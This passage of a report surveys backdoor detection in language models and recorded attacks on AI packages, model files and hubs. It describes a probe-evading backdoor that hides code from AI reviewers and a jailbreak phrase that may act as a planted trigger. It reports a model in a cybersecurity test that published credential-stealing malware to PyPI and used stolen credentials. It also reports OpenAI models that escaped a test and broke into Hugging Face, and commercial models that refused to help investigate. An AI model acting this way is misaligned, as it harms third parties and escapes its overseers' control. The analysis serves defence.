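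BAIT searches for the payload rather than the trigger. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a model trained repeatedly on one fixed reply learns a strong link from the reply's first word to the rest. Some of that link remains even when the trigger is absent. If the payload is "Bananas are the finest fruit", BAIT starts the model's answers to 20 ordinary prompts with "Bananas". A clean model continues differently for each prompt, while the backdoored model tends to continue with the rest of the payload every time. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word, so it tests 32,000 starting points instead of 10³¹ sequences.

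Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. BAIT averaged 0.98, and the five adapted methods averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the probabilities the model assigns to each next token, so a customer who rents a model could use it if the supplier reveals them. It is designed for payloads that are always the same text, so it has no fixed sequence to find in a coding agent that writes a different bug for each project.

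*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. This training might help with models like Lamerton and Roger's, which had learned a rule from demonstrations but never described it when questioned.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop detectors of this kind. Universities and companies submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), calls trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach. The table gives AUC scores for three teams that used it. A single score means that only one of the three teams has a listed result.

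| Round | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Finding objects in images, February 2023 | 0.93 | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BAIT was one of the detectors with a perfect score on language models, but that round was a narrow test. Every trigger and payload was a fixed sequence of tokens, and the organisers accepted a backdoored model only if its payload appeared more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers later ran the four top detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller models, the same change lowered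 the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. An attacker who gets many chances, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, may find an unreliable backdoor good enough.

Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about language models than the perfect scores would suggest. They call these models a security crisis, and argue that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers have made traditional detection obsolete. The programme did not evaluate agents or models with more than about seven billion weights. Teams also tended to tune their detectors to each round, and NIST warns on its results page that a score applies only to the dataset the detector was tested on.

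False alarms were a persistent problem, and some came from real weaknesses in the model. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and a patch of grass will then work much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans. A program that reconstructs triggers can easily mistake one for a backdoor.

### Probes

A probe watches the model while it runs. At any point in a text, a layer's activity is a long list of numbers, h. To build a simple probe, a researcher records h for many texts in which the model is about to misbehave and for many in which it is not, and subtracts one average from the other:

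d = average h before misbehaviour − average h before normal behaviour

The probe then scores new text by the product d · h, and raises the alarm when the score is high.

In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had built. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes had an AUC above 0.99. They did this well even when the researchers built them from generic pairs of texts that contained no hint of the trigger. In one pair, both texts contain a question to the model about whether it is doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other.

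Such a probe, however, responds only when the trigger appears, so it can protect a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor. The result also may not apply widely. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to switch behaviour sharply on a single condition, which may produce a clearer signal than a bad disposition that a model picks up without anyone planting it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the signal may not appear in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

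The TrojAI researchers built probes for the backdoors in 40 language models, using labelled examples of each trigger. The probe at the best layer had a median AUC of 0.993. Scores depended a good deal on how the attacker planted the backdoor. They were close to 1 when the payload came directly after the trigger, but many were nearer 0.8 when the payload could come at any later point.

Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, tested a backdoor built to evade probes. It makes a model act as though any passage between two markers were missing. An attacker could use it to get bad code past an AI reviewer. In one test, a coding model with 80 billion weights reviewed 18 files, each with a security hole between the markers. The original model flagged all 18, and the backdoored one flagged eight. A version that had no access to the marked passages also flagged eight, sometimes by guessing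 from the surrounding code, so the backdoored model's eight flags don't show that it read the passages.

In simple versions of this backdoor, the model denied that the passage existed, but a probe could still recover its content from the model's internal activity 57 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance. Russinovich then trained six models, with 4 billion to 120 billion weights, to keep any information from leaving the passage. The probes did little or no better than chance on these models.

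The hardening left a different trace in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on every earlier one. Russinovich divided later tokens' attention to the marked passage by their attention to an equally long passage just before it. This ratio was between 0.76 and 1.97 in the original models and between 0.0002 and 0.43 in the hardened ones. When he left out the part of the training that reduced attention, the ratio returned to normal, but the probe could then recover the content every time. He does not claim that a cleverer attacker would also have to choose which of the two tests to evade.

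These measurements require the auditor to know which markers to try. Given a list of 192 candidates, Russinovich's method ranked the true one first for every suspect model, but it could not discover the markers without a list. An auditor who knows the exact markers hardly needs the weights, because they can put eight facts between the markers and ask the model about each. An ordinary model recovers all eight, while a hardened one recovers none.

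### Microsoft's scanner

A group at Microsoft has tried to do without the list. The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* starts from the model's files alone and goes through four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it write. With no message to answer, a fine-tuned model often repeats pieces of its training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, most of them varying how random the output is.
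2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts. It flags the model if one of them makes the answers to different questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the share of generated programs that contain security holes.

The first step works because the models in these tests had memorised their poisoned examples better than their clean ones. The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

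score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

Attention here means how much the rest of the prompt draws on the fragment. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the request that follows. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, and it falls when the payload is a fixed phrase. The last term is low when the fragment shifts the model's output away from what it would otherwise have been. A low total therefore suggests that the fragment is a trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each of these terms counts.

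Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

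They also ran BAIT on some of the same models. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished after 24 hours | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77 | 83 |

BAIT's rates are lower than expected from its developers' own results. It often returned another common string that scored higher than the true payload, and its running time grows with vocabulary size. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival method and deserves some caution, but the gap between the two results suggests that detectors lose accuracy on models their developers did not choose.

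The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. The search is therefore easier than checking every possible five-token string. But attackers can train a backdoor not to respond to strings that are merely similar to the trigger, as adversarial training sometimes did by accident in *Sleeper Agents*.

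The test models were also unusually easy to scan in one respect, because half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed phrase were poisoned. Each model therefore saw the same trigger about 1,300 times in a small dataset. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents made up less than 0.01% of the training text, and nobody has shown that the scanner would make such a model repeat them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's method on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned data. A backdoor made by editing a few neurons may leave no poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

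Only the first two steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the whole scanner does. The third step gave most weight to entropy when the payload was a fixed phrase and to attention when it was insecure code, and the fourth used a different test for each. Someone looking for an agent that leaks passwords would have to write a new test. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin. The scanner can't examine a model that customers reach only over the internet. It was designed mainly for fixed triggers, so it may also miss backdoors that respond to the meaning or context of a request.

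### Imitating the suspect model

Haselhorst and colleagues assume even less about the backdoor, but they need a second model that is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for those where their internal activity differs most.

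One test model quoted the villain Voldemort to users who expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger stood out very strongly. Prompts close to the trigger also stood out a little, which makes the method useful because a defender who doesn't know the trigger may still test a prompt close to it.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how far the two models disagreed. They scored the top ten groups in each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, while a random order would have scored about 0.01 or 0.02. The test was somewhat easier because the researchers had asked for a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. If the trigger is a random string of characters, there may be no related topic to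 find.

The paper also tests its method against an attacker who trains the suspect model to stay close to the clean one. The attacker could not hide the signal without also weakening the backdoor. A person still has to judge whether anything on the list of the model's ten strangest topics is sinister, because a clean model would produce such a list too.

### Reading the weights alone

The fastest detectors never run the model. They calculate statistics of its weights and look for values that training without a backdoor would be unlikely to produce. In TrojAI, this worked best on small models, when the teams had example models, both clean and backdoored, to learn from. On large models, a backdoor's effect on these statistics was too small to stand out among so many weights.

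Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, shows how little a backdoor can change a model. In one experiment, he took five and a half minutes to plant a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, by changing between five and six thousand of them, or about 0.0002 per cent. On eight ordinary test prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at every position he checked. The change was conspicuous when the altered file was compared with the original, but a buyer often has only one copy.

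His scanner can work without the original. It checks the weights, searches for triggers, uses probes and inspects the model's output. He tried it on 22 models, five of them backdoored.

| Verdict | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| "Backdoored" | 4 | 0 |
| "Suspicious" | 1 | 17 |
| Clean | 0 | 0 |

The scanner never wrongly reported a backdoor, but it didn't clear any model either. A company that rejected every suspicious model would have had none left to use, and one that accepted them would have let in the fifth backdoor. Tanveer also developed the scanner on these same models, so it might do worse on others. GPT-6 Astra likewise cleared none of the checkpoints from Zeng and colleagues.

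### One backdoored model in a thousand

How useful a detector is to a buyer or a model hub depends on how common backdoors are. Zeng and colleagues' small statistical detector caught 91.4 per cent of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of the clean ones. Nobody knows what proportion of models have backdoors, but suppose that a hub scans 100,000 models with this detector and that one in 1,000 has a backdoor.

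| | Models | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 91 | 9 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 9,690 | 90,210 |

The hub would have 9,781 flagged models, of which 91 really had a backdoor. In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flagged models with a backdoor = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.001, t = 0.914 and f = 0.097, this is 0.0093, or fewer than one in 100. The hub would have to investigate more than 100 models for each backdoor it found, and some investigations might take weeks.

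For half of the flagged models to be backdoored, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1,100. Showing that a detector achieves this rate would take tests on more than 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. Zeng and colleagues tested their detector on 31 clean checkpoints, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested theirs on 13.

Running a second, equally good detector on the flagged models would help. If their mistakes were independent, about 8 per cent of the models flagged by both detectors would have a backdoor. Real detectors are likely to share some mistakes, because a natural trojan that fools one may well fool another. But Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team.

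A flag is more likely to be correct when the buyer already has reason to suspect the model. If one in ten models from a doubtful source has a backdoor, just over half of the flagged ones do. In the hub's case, a negative result lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. But that holds only for the kind of backdoor the detector was trained to recognise. An attacker who tests a model against the same detector before uploading it can keep changing the model until it passes.

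### What interpretability would have to supply

Each of these methods looks for a sign that its designers expect a backdoor to leave. Proving a model clean is a larger task, because the inspector has to show that no input leads to the harmful behaviour. That would require an account of everything the network does, and interpretability research is the obvious place to look for one.

Tools that look inside a model do best when the researcher already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a fixed string appeared. Sparse autoencoders found features in the models' activity that distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Other features did, and removing those could suppress the switch. An inspector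 who finds a feature that responds to something odd therefore still has to work out whether it affects the model's behaviour.

Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger can still fail to find the backdoor inside the model. Reese and colleagues report an experiment with two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor that a single word activated. Researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers, and many of the features had a recognizable meaning, such as quantities or music. They then compared texts containing the trigger word with texts containing a harmless word that is about as common. If the autoencoders had isolated the backdoor, only the trigger should have produced an unusual change in the backdoored model. The harmless word produced similar changes, so the researchers could not attribute any feature to the backdoor.

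An inspector can often name a worrying payload, such as an agent sending out passwords, but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would make it produce the payload, then compared those changes with known features to guess the trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

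An inspector who knows neither the trigger nor the payload has no particular feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a large sample of text, and if the trigger never occurs in that sample, the autoencoder has no example to learn from. A complete explanation of the model would have to cover parts of the network that ordinary text hardly uses, including how they would behave on inputs nobody has tried. Even that would not reveal the secret behind the cryptographic backdoors. Researchers currently judge an explanation mainly by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on ordinary text. By that standard, an explanation could be 99.9 per cent accurate and still omit the seven neurons that Zeng and colleagues edited, which do almost nothing until the trigger appears.

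## Recorded attacks on AI packages, model files and platforms

In nearly all the confirmed cases outside the laboratory, attackers tampered with the ordinary software around a model. Most of them wanted passwords and access keys, and they rarely needed a method as subtle as editing seven neurons.

### Software packages

AI developers work mostly in Python and install packages from PyPI, a public index that anyone can upload to. A package runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, so a malicious release can read everything that person can read.

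PyTorch, the library on which most AI researchers build their networks, was an early target. Its team publishes a nightly build with the latest changes, and in December 2022 the Linux version needed a package called torchtriton, which the team kept on its own server. Somebody registered the unused name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package, which the standard installer then fetched instead of the real one. This kind of attack is known as dependency confusion. The malicious package collected login keys, details of the machine and files from the user's home folder, and sent them out disguised as look-ups of internet addresses. It did so only when a program loaded the package explicitly, which PyTorch did not do by default. The exposure lasted from 25 to 30 December, when the PyTorch team learned of the package and told users to uninstall it. The package's owner later described it as security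 research, although it had copied people's private keys. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite the case as proof that one malicious dependency can breach a whole development pipeline.

By 2026 attackers were targeting packages that work more directly with AI models. LiteLLM lets a program call many companies' models through one interface, so a machine that runs it often holds access keys for several AI services. In *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, Arghire (2026) reports that in October hackers obtained login tokens for the command-line tool of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They used the tokens both to submit malicious LiteLLM packages and to approve them, so the approval step gave no protection. The packages went out through PyPI and Docker, a system for distributing software in ready-to-run bundles.

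Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the theft worked through the release's Python startup hooks, which are instructions that Python carries out every time it starts. The malware therefore ran even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026), the malware could also download and run further code, which let the attackers change the payload after installation.

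A month later, attackers used the same kind of hook in two releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that they sought secrets for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions, two services that build and publish software automatically. A thief with such secrets may be able to publish the next malicious release under another trusted name. PyPI no longer carries either release, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, stresses that this was the official package, so a developer who checked the publisher's name would have found nothing wrong.

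A worm spreads automatically from one victim to the next, using the credentials it steals to copy itself. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* traces a worm called Miasma to an earlier one, Shai-Hulud, which a group known as TeamPCP released among JavaScript packages in September 2025. Shai-Hulud ran when a developer installed an infected package, while Miasma ran when a developer merely opened an infected project. According to Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026), somebody used a contributor's stolen account on 5 June 2026 to add configuration files to one of Microsoft's public repositories. These files would run a program that collected credentials when anyone opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code.

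GitHub responded by disabling 73 Microsoft repositories, which took 105 seconds according to NSFOCUS. Kurmi traces the shutdown to a malicious change in a single repository, so the total of 73 reflects GitHub's caution as much as the worm's spread.

Coding agents can spread malicious packages as well as be compromised by them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises a report by the security firm Mandiant about an intruder who took over a running coding assistant session at a software company. The assistant recommended a poisoned package, which stole the company's GitHub tokens once it was installed. The intruder then released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through about 100 internal repositories.

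Trent also describes an attack that an AI model carried out without a human attacker. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 found instructions that mentioned a nonexistent package. It wrote the package with code to steal credentials, opened a PyPI account and published it. The model had noted in its reasoning that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it believed it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's defences removed it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to gain further access.

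### Model files that run code

A model's weights are numbers, but some of the files that store them can also run code when loaded. Python's pickle format, which older PyTorch files use, stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call functions with given arguments, so an attacker can write a pickle file that makes a computer connect to the attacker's server while it loads the model.

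Verma and Patel cite a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or fewer than one in 2,500. When malicious models are that rare, even a fairly accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms, as happens when scanning for backdoored weights.

In practice, scanners seem to flag far more models than they confirm as malicious. By April 2025 another company, Protect AI, had scanned Hugging Face's public repositories and reported "unsafe" or "suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, more than a hundred times JFrog's count. The companies used different methods and scanned at different times, and an unsafe file is not necessarily malicious. Many of the functions that an attacker would call also have legitimate uses, and some files that do run unexpected code are harmless demonstrations by security researchers. Someone therefore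 still has to judge why a file calls the functions that a scanner lists.

A newer format called safetensors removes the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions for the computer to run. A developer who accepts only this format is safe from this kind of attack, but not from separate program files that come with a model. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because that backdoor is also stored as numbers. Verma and Patel therefore warn that code scanners will miss such backdoors.

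### Tools for coding agents

In the autumn of 2026, an attacker got into Cursor through Fireworks AI, the platform that hosted the model underlying Cursor's Composer 2. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy recordings of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training its models. A few of the recordings contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used those to reach some of Cursor's business software, archived source code and customer-support messages, and found more credentials there.

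The key was read-only, so the attacker could copy this training material but not add to it. A key with write access would have let an outsider add poisoned data, which most poisoning experiments assume an attacker can do.

On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to plant altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's add-on store. The copies went straight into the store's cache, the local stock of files it distributes to users, so the attacker did not have to deceive Anthropic or the public registry that supplies the store. Cursor's *Security notice* gives the period of exposure as 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users received the altered extension. According to Cursor, its monitoring had already detected the intruder and its staff were cancelling credentials, but they had not yet cancelled the one used to plant the copies.

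The extension tried to install a traditional backdoor using SSH, the standard way to log in to a computer remotely (Microsoft, *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor*, 2026). The malicious code added the attacker's key to the list of keys the computer accepts, tried to switch on remote login, and tried about once a minute to connect to the attacker's server. It also installed scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension.

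The attacker could not have logged in to most machines, because turning on remote login requires administrator rights that the extension did not have. The malicious code still sent details of the computer to the attacker. It also left the new key in a plain text file, and Cursor published a one-line command that affected users could run to find it.

A flaw that security researchers announced in September could have caused similar harm without any break-in at a store. Coding agents take plugins from marketplaces. A careful marketplace reviews a plugin once and then pins it by recording a hash that identifies the exact version reviewed, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository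 could make the agent install different code and still report a match. Trent adds that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could turn malicious without the user doing anything.

The missing check takes one line of code, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had added it by the time the flaw became public, about three months after AIR reported it. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. The vendors' fixes confirm that the flaw was real, though AIR has a reason to stress the danger because it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. Plugin4Shell was a vulnerability rather than a backdoor, since nobody suggests that four companies left out the check on purpose. None of these accounts describes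 an attacker using it.

Agents also load skills, which are bundles of written instructions and scripts for particular tasks. Trent cites two surveys whose results differ widely because they counted different things. The security company Snyk found at least one critical issue in 13.4 per cent of the skills it examined. A later study of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed that 157 were malicious, or about 0.16 per cent, and a single attacker was responsible for more than half of them. A malicious skill may include harmful instructions written in ordinary prose, which scanners built to examine code often miss.

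### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Someone who controls a model hub could in principle alter models that thousands of companies download. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, the largest hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's automatic processing of uploaded datasets to run code on one of its machines. The intruder took credentials from that machine and moved through several internal clusters of computers over a weekend.

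The disclosure attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, but the model and who was behind it were unknown. Five days later, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the intrusion after escaping from a security test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions led nowhere, but the rest were enough to find a way through. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, noted that the agent always tried destructive commands on the cloud systems with a setting that only simulates the result.

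Hugging Face detected the intrusion when a language model it uses to sort security alerts identified several as related. The company then tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

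The disclosure's statements about tampering matter most to people who download models. Hugging Face verified that its published software packages and container images were clean, but it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, which is a weaker assurance. OpenAI's agents were trying to complete a test and had no apparent reason to plant a backdoor, but an intruder with such a reason would have faced the same defences.

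### Backdoors in the weights

The best-known altered model on a public hub is PoisonGPT, which Mithril Security created as a demonstration in July 2023. The company took GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and changed a single fact by adjusting one part of the network. The edited model generated the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face from an account with EleutherAI's name minus one letter. On a standard test, the edited and original models scored within about 0.1 percentage points of each other.

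PoisonGPT's trigger was a question about the first Moon landing, so anyone who happened to ask one would have received the planted answer. Mithril, which was developing a product to certify where models come from, announced the edit itself. The demonstration proved that an impostor could place an edited model on the hub, but not how often anyone had done so with bad intentions.

A claim from early 2025 comes closer to a real attack. Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous author of jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules), had posted many of them in public code repositories. 0din, a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, publicised a test of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. With web search turned off, a short phrase associated with those jailbreaks was enough to make R1 stop refusing requests. The proposed explanation was that DeepSeek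 had trained R1 on the repositories and the model had learned to treat the phrase as a command. If so, an outsider had planted a backdoor in a leading model just by publishing text.

The idea is plausible but unproven. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, and popular jailbreaks circulate in far more copies than that. But DeepSeek has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the texts were in it or that they passed the company's filters. R1 was also vulnerable to many kinds of jailbreak. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco attacked it with 50 harmful prompts from a standard test, and it blocked none of them. A phrase that works on such a model may do so because it resembles other jailbreaks or puts the model into an unusual style of writing, even if no association was planted.

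Because R1's weights are public, anyone could test these explanations. A researcher could compare the phrase with equally strange unpublished phrases, then try all of them on a model trained before Pliny posted the texts. If the unpublished phrases worked equally well, there would be no reason to suspect a backdoor. If only the published phrase worked, and only on R1, the claim would be much stronger, although only DeepSeek's records could show which documents were responsible. Without that comparison, the case is weak evidence of poisoning.

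No public report has confirmed that an attacker planted a backdoor in the weights of a model that other people used. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in an attack either.

### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Attacks through code leave traces because they have to do something on the victim's machine. The false extension changed a list of login keys and kept contacting a server. The PyTorch impostor made many odd address look-ups, and the agents inside Hugging Face left thousands of events in a log. Security companies also watch PyPI for new releases that behave like this and can often issue a warning within hours.

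A dormant backdoor in a model's weights sits in a file the victim meant to load. The model opens no connection and steals no password until the trigger appears. Even then, investigators may mistake the payload for an ordinary bug, correct it and end the investigation.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose there are N backdoored models in use, and each has an independent chance d that somebody will find and confirm its backdoor. Then

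chance of no confirmed cases = (1 − d)ᴺ

If d, the chance that a given backdoored model would have been found and confirmed, is 0.5, even five such models would leave only a 3 per cent chance of no confirmed cases, so the lack of cases would be strong evidence that there are very few. If d is 0.001, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of no confirmed cases with 3,000 backdoored models. The true value of d for weight backdoors is unknown, but the results of audits and detectors suggest that it is low. Few people are looking for these backdoors. When Zeng and colleagues tested their detectors, they treated 103 public checkpoints as clean because they had not edited them. If one had contained somebody else's backdoor, a correct detection would have counted as a false alarm.

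Another, simpler explanation for the empty record is that attackers have easier options. A thief who takes over a popular package can collect credentials from many companies the same day. Someone who backdoors a model has to persuade people to choose it over thousands of others, hope that the backdoor survives their fine-tuning and compression, and then get the trigger into the model's input. The attacker who copied Cursor's recordings of coding sessions used the credentials in them to get into other systems.

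This probably explains most of the behavior of criminals who want money quickly. It is a less convincing explanation for an attacker who can wait for years and wants to influence a model's decisions, because stolen passwords don't provide that influence. Backdoors are also becoming easier to plant, now that a coding agent can work out for itself how to edit one into a model.

A large survey of public checkpoints would be more informative than another year without reports. Researchers could first use planted examples to establish that their detector finds half of all backdoors of a certain kind. If they then investigated every flag and confirmed none, they could conclude that few of the scanned models contained that kind of backdoor. The result would not cover other kinds of backdoors, or commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot scan.

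## Government accusations about chips and models

Governments and journalists have made accusations against suppliers that go well beyond what has been confirmed. An accuser may have intelligence it can't publish, or may want to hurt a competitor. Outsiders have to judge an accusation by the public evidence and the supplier's reply, and can also consider how hard it would have been to produce better evidence.

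### A chip like a grain of rice

In October 2018, Robertson and Riley claimed in *The Big Hack*, a Bloomberg Businessweek cover story, that Chinese military operatives had got factories to add a chip not much bigger than a grain of rice to server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. The chip supposedly let attackers alter the software a server ran. Robertson and Riley named Apple and Amazon among almost 30 affected companies and cited 17 unnamed people who confirmed parts of the account. They did not produce a tampered board or the results of a test on one.

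Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm that Supermicro hired examined a sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a second one in 2021, based on more than 50 sources. Supermicro rejected that story too.

The number of sources is the best argument for the story. The attack is also feasible, since the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a similar implant on a Supermicro board in December 2018. But an added chip on a motherboard is far easier to find and photograph than an altered transistor inside a processor. If companies had removed thousands of such boards, somebody could have kept one, yet nobody has shown one in public in eight years. The lack of a public example counts against the story but doesn't disprove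 it, since an intelligence agency might be keeping the evidence secret.

### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (TRT World, 2025). It identified no suspicious component and described no test, but asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

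China's best evidence came from Bill Foster, a US congressman who designed chips when he worked as a physicist. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he had described his plans for a bill calling for rules to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He said much of the tracking technology was already built into NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Any government would have questions about a foreign chip if lawmakers in its home country were discussing a remote lock. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice.

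However, the fact that Congress might require a lock in future chips doesn't show that the H20 has one. The regulator may also have wanted to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20, because it acted about two weeks after the Trump administration let NVIDIA resume sales of the chip, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that nobody should build a kill switch into a chip, even for good reasons. Anyone who discovered how to operate a hard-wired kill switch could disable hospital scanners or air-traffic systems, and the owner could not remove the switch. NVIDIA cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip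 gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned the scheme.

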